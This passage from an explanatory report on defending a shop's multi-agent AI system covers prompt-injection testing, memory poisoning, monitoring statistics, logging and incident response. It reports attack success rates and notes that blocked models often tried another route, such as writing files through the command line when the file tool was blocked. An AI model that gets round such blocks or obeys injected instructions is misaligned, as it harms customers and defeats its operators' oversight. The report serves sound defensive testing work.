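| The model refused | 451 | 50% |
| The model began the harmful work, then stopped | 124 | 14% |
| The model did the harmful work, but the agent's software blocked it | 82 | 9% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27% |

A test of the whole system would show only the overall rate of 27%. The breakdown shows that the software stopped only a quarter of the 325 attacks that got past the model. One reason is that blocked models often tried another way to do the same thing, such as writing a file through the command line when the file tool was blocked. An owner who saw only the overall rate might have bought a better model without fixing the software.

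OpenClaw with the model Kimi K2.7 had a perfect score against one of the attacks because the software caught every attempt, even though the model obeyed every time. A whole-system test would have rated this combination the same as an agent whose model always refused, but a single gap in the software could have let all the attacks through.

Han designed the attacks to produce a mix of outcomes, so 27% is not an estimate of the risk in ordinary use. A language model also sorted most of the runs. Its two rounds of judgments agreed on about 90% of them, and people decided the rest.

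The shop can test some layers without involving a model. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, recommends in *AI security testing* sending forged tool calls straight to the software that checks them. If the refund calculator ever accepts another customer's order number, the shop should fix that bug in the code, however rarely it occurs. To test document retrieval, OWASP suggests adding a test document by the normal route, checking whether a search finds it, and only then checking whether the model follows its instructions.

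Labels need a similar test. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats content as trusted if someone forgets to label it. The shop should remove a label on purpose and confirm that its own software treats the unlabeled content as untrusted.

A change that helps with one weakness may not help with another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling models to prefer the main task over later text that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 23 out of 90 to none in two scenarios that relied on forged authority, but they stayed at 18 out of 45 in a scenario where the attacker wanted a password.

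The shop needs to test the whole system as well as each layer separately, since agents that resist an attack individually can fail together. It should run all the tests again whenever it changes a model, a tool or an instruction.

### What official guidance covers

There is still little official guidance for systems with several agents. NIST plans security controls for them, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* so far lists only an outline for predictive AI as available for review. (The title follows a September 2026 order requiring US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that established security practice still applies to agents but needs adapting.

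In May 2026, agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, announced by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026). The agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods mature, as quoted by TinyFish. For the shop, that means preferring payments it can cancel, even if the customer waits a day longer.

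OWASP's advice is the most practical of these. Besides the tests above, it covers unexpected choices by an orchestrator, false messages between agents and attempts by an agent to alter its own logs. OWASP also tells testers to report what they left untested. Memory has often gone untested. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which runs to April 2026, tested attacks that build up over several sessions, though MPBench and MemoryDojo now do.

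### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the shop tries an attack 50 times and it never works. The true success rate could still be several per cent. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, the shop needs enough trials that an attack with a 1% success rate would have at most a 5% chance of failing every time. Solving 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives n = 299. A claim of less than 0.1% requires 2,995 trials, again with no successes. If one attempt succeeds, the 1% claim requires 473 trials in total. The shop should choose the number of trials beforehand instead of stopping when the result looks good.

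The rate fell to zero in each of Jain and colleagues' forged-authority scenarios, but each scenario had 45 contests, so by the same calculation the true rate could still be about 6%.

The trials must also resemble the attacks the shop is worried about. If the system resists 299 versions of one refund request, that is no evidence that it would resist a malicious note in a courier's records. Each kind of attack needs its own series of trials, so it makes sense to devote most of the trials to attacks on payments and private data.

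Even a success rate below 1% may be too high when attackers can easily try again. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. In practice, attempts are not fully independent. If they had been, each with a 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time. Some situations resisted repeated attacks much better than others, and the shop can only find out which by repeating its own tests.

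### When most alarms are false

In the earlier example based on RerouteGuard, most alarms were false because attacks were rare. A formula gives the share of real alarms for any rate of attack. If a is the share of messages that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the filter catches and f the share of honest messages that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

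The table keeps that example's assumptions, with 100,000 messages a month, every attack caught and f at 2.5%, and varies the number of attacks.

| Attacks per month | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,250 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 2,475 | 29% |
| 100 | 2,498 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 2,500 | 0.4% |

With 100 attacks a month, staff who spent two minutes on each alarm would need 87 hours to find them all. They would probably stop reading carefully long before they finished. The filter already catches every attack, so better detection can't help, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.25% would raise the share of alarms that are real from 3.8% to 29%.

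Raising an alarm only when the filter flags at least three of a customer's ten messages is cheaper than building a better filter. An honest customer has about a 1 in 600 chance of triggering this alarm, so 10,000 such customers would produce about 16 false alarms instead of 2,500. The real number would be higher because a customer with an unusual writing style will set off the filter repeatedly. An attacker who uses a new account for every message would also escape the rule, so the shop still needs to watch its totals.

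### What to log and watch

To be able to investigate the system's decisions later, the shop should log the account, the router's score, the model chosen and the model that answered for each message. It should also log which notes the system recalled and where they came from, which agent called which tool, the inputs to that call and the result of any policy check. Software outside the agents should write these records to a place the agents can't reach. Logs contain customers' private messages, so the shop also has to limit who reads them and how long it keeps them.

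The share of a customer's messages that reach the strong model is one of the easiest signs to watch. If 20% of messages normally reach it and each message is independent, the chance that at least 12 of one customer's 20 messages reach it is about 1 in 10,000. Messages often aren't independent, because a person with a difficult fault asks several difficult questions. An unusually high share should therefore lead someone to read the conversation rather than close the account.

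To detect attackers who use many accounts, the shop can watch the daily share across all accounts. At 3,300 messages a day, that share should stay within about 1.4 percentage points of 20% on most days if it varies only by chance. A jump to 25% has some other cause, but that cause may be a faulty batch of blenders rather than an attack.

Software can keep a list of the sequences of agents and tools that appear in normal work and report new ones. In the first weeks nearly every sequence will be new, so the software should start by reporting those that end in a payment, an email or a change to an account. This check will miss an attack that passes false information through a familiar sequence.

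To monitor memory, the shop should count how many sessions and customers each note reaches. A note that the system recalled twice last week and 200 times today deserves attention, especially if it came from a new account. Because a recalled note may not have affected any decisions, staff can replay some of those sessions in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the note, and see whether the decisions differ.

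### What public route monitoring adds

Internet networks announce their routes to one another, so RIPE NCC and others can collect the announcements at many points and publish them. This let outsiders trace the hijacks of YouTube and Softaculous in detail. An AI system's decisions are private, so a business like the shop that sees a strange note or sequence of agents usually can't find out whether others have seen it too.

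The shop can copy part of the idea by regularly sending its own test messages through each route that customers use. It knows which model, notes and tools each message should involve, so it can detect a change without waiting for a complaint. It could also share the addresses of hostile pages and the fingerprints of malicious tools with other businesses, without sharing customers' conversations. Respondents in Riggs and colleagues' report wanted governments to help with this kind of sharing.

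Monitoring can help stop an attack only if someone receives the alarm and has the authority to act on it at any hour. The Softaculous hijackers continued their attack even though public observers could see their false routes.

### When an alarm proves true

Staff should first stop further harm, even if they don't yet understand the attack. About 140 more messages arrive every hour, and any of them might cause the system to retrieve a poisoned note.

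| What staff have confirmed | Do first | Do next |
|---|---|---|
| An account is forcing the use of the strong model | Cap its strong-model answers | Look for related accounts |
| Outside text led to an improper payment | Turn off automatic payments | Review recent refunds and cancel those still pending |
| A false note is affecting many sessions | Stop recalling it and pause all saving | Trace its source, copies and effects |
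| A gateway is changing replies | Connect directly to the provider | Replace every key the gateway held |
| A partner's agent is passing on hostile requests | Stop accepting its messages | Send the partner the signed messages |

The shop needs a simple fallback ready for when staff can't tell how far an attack has spread. The fallback could send every message to one model, turn off long-term memory and pass all refunds to staff. At the prices used earlier, sending everything to the strong model would cost about $67 a day instead of $19, which is affordable for a few days. If the attacker is trying to raise the bill, the fallback should use the cheap model.

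Staff should copy the logs and the memory before deleting anything, because removing a false note immediately may destroy the evidence of which sessions used it. Truong-Le and colleagues distinguish repairs, such as cleaning memory or restoring an earlier version of a tool, from recovery work such as revoking access and notifying the people affected. Customers who received wrong safety advice need a message that day, before the repairs are complete.

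The shop should practise all this with a simulated attack and time the response. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, suggests measuring the time to containment and the number of undetected malicious actions. A drill may show, for example, that only one programmer knows how to turn off payments.

Before turning a disabled function back on, staff should replay the original attack many times against the repaired system. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same, unrepaired models, about a third of the attempts failed. Even if every replay had a one-in-three chance of failing, three in a row would fail about 4% of the time without any repair. Staff should then adapt the attack to the repair, because the attacker will do the same.
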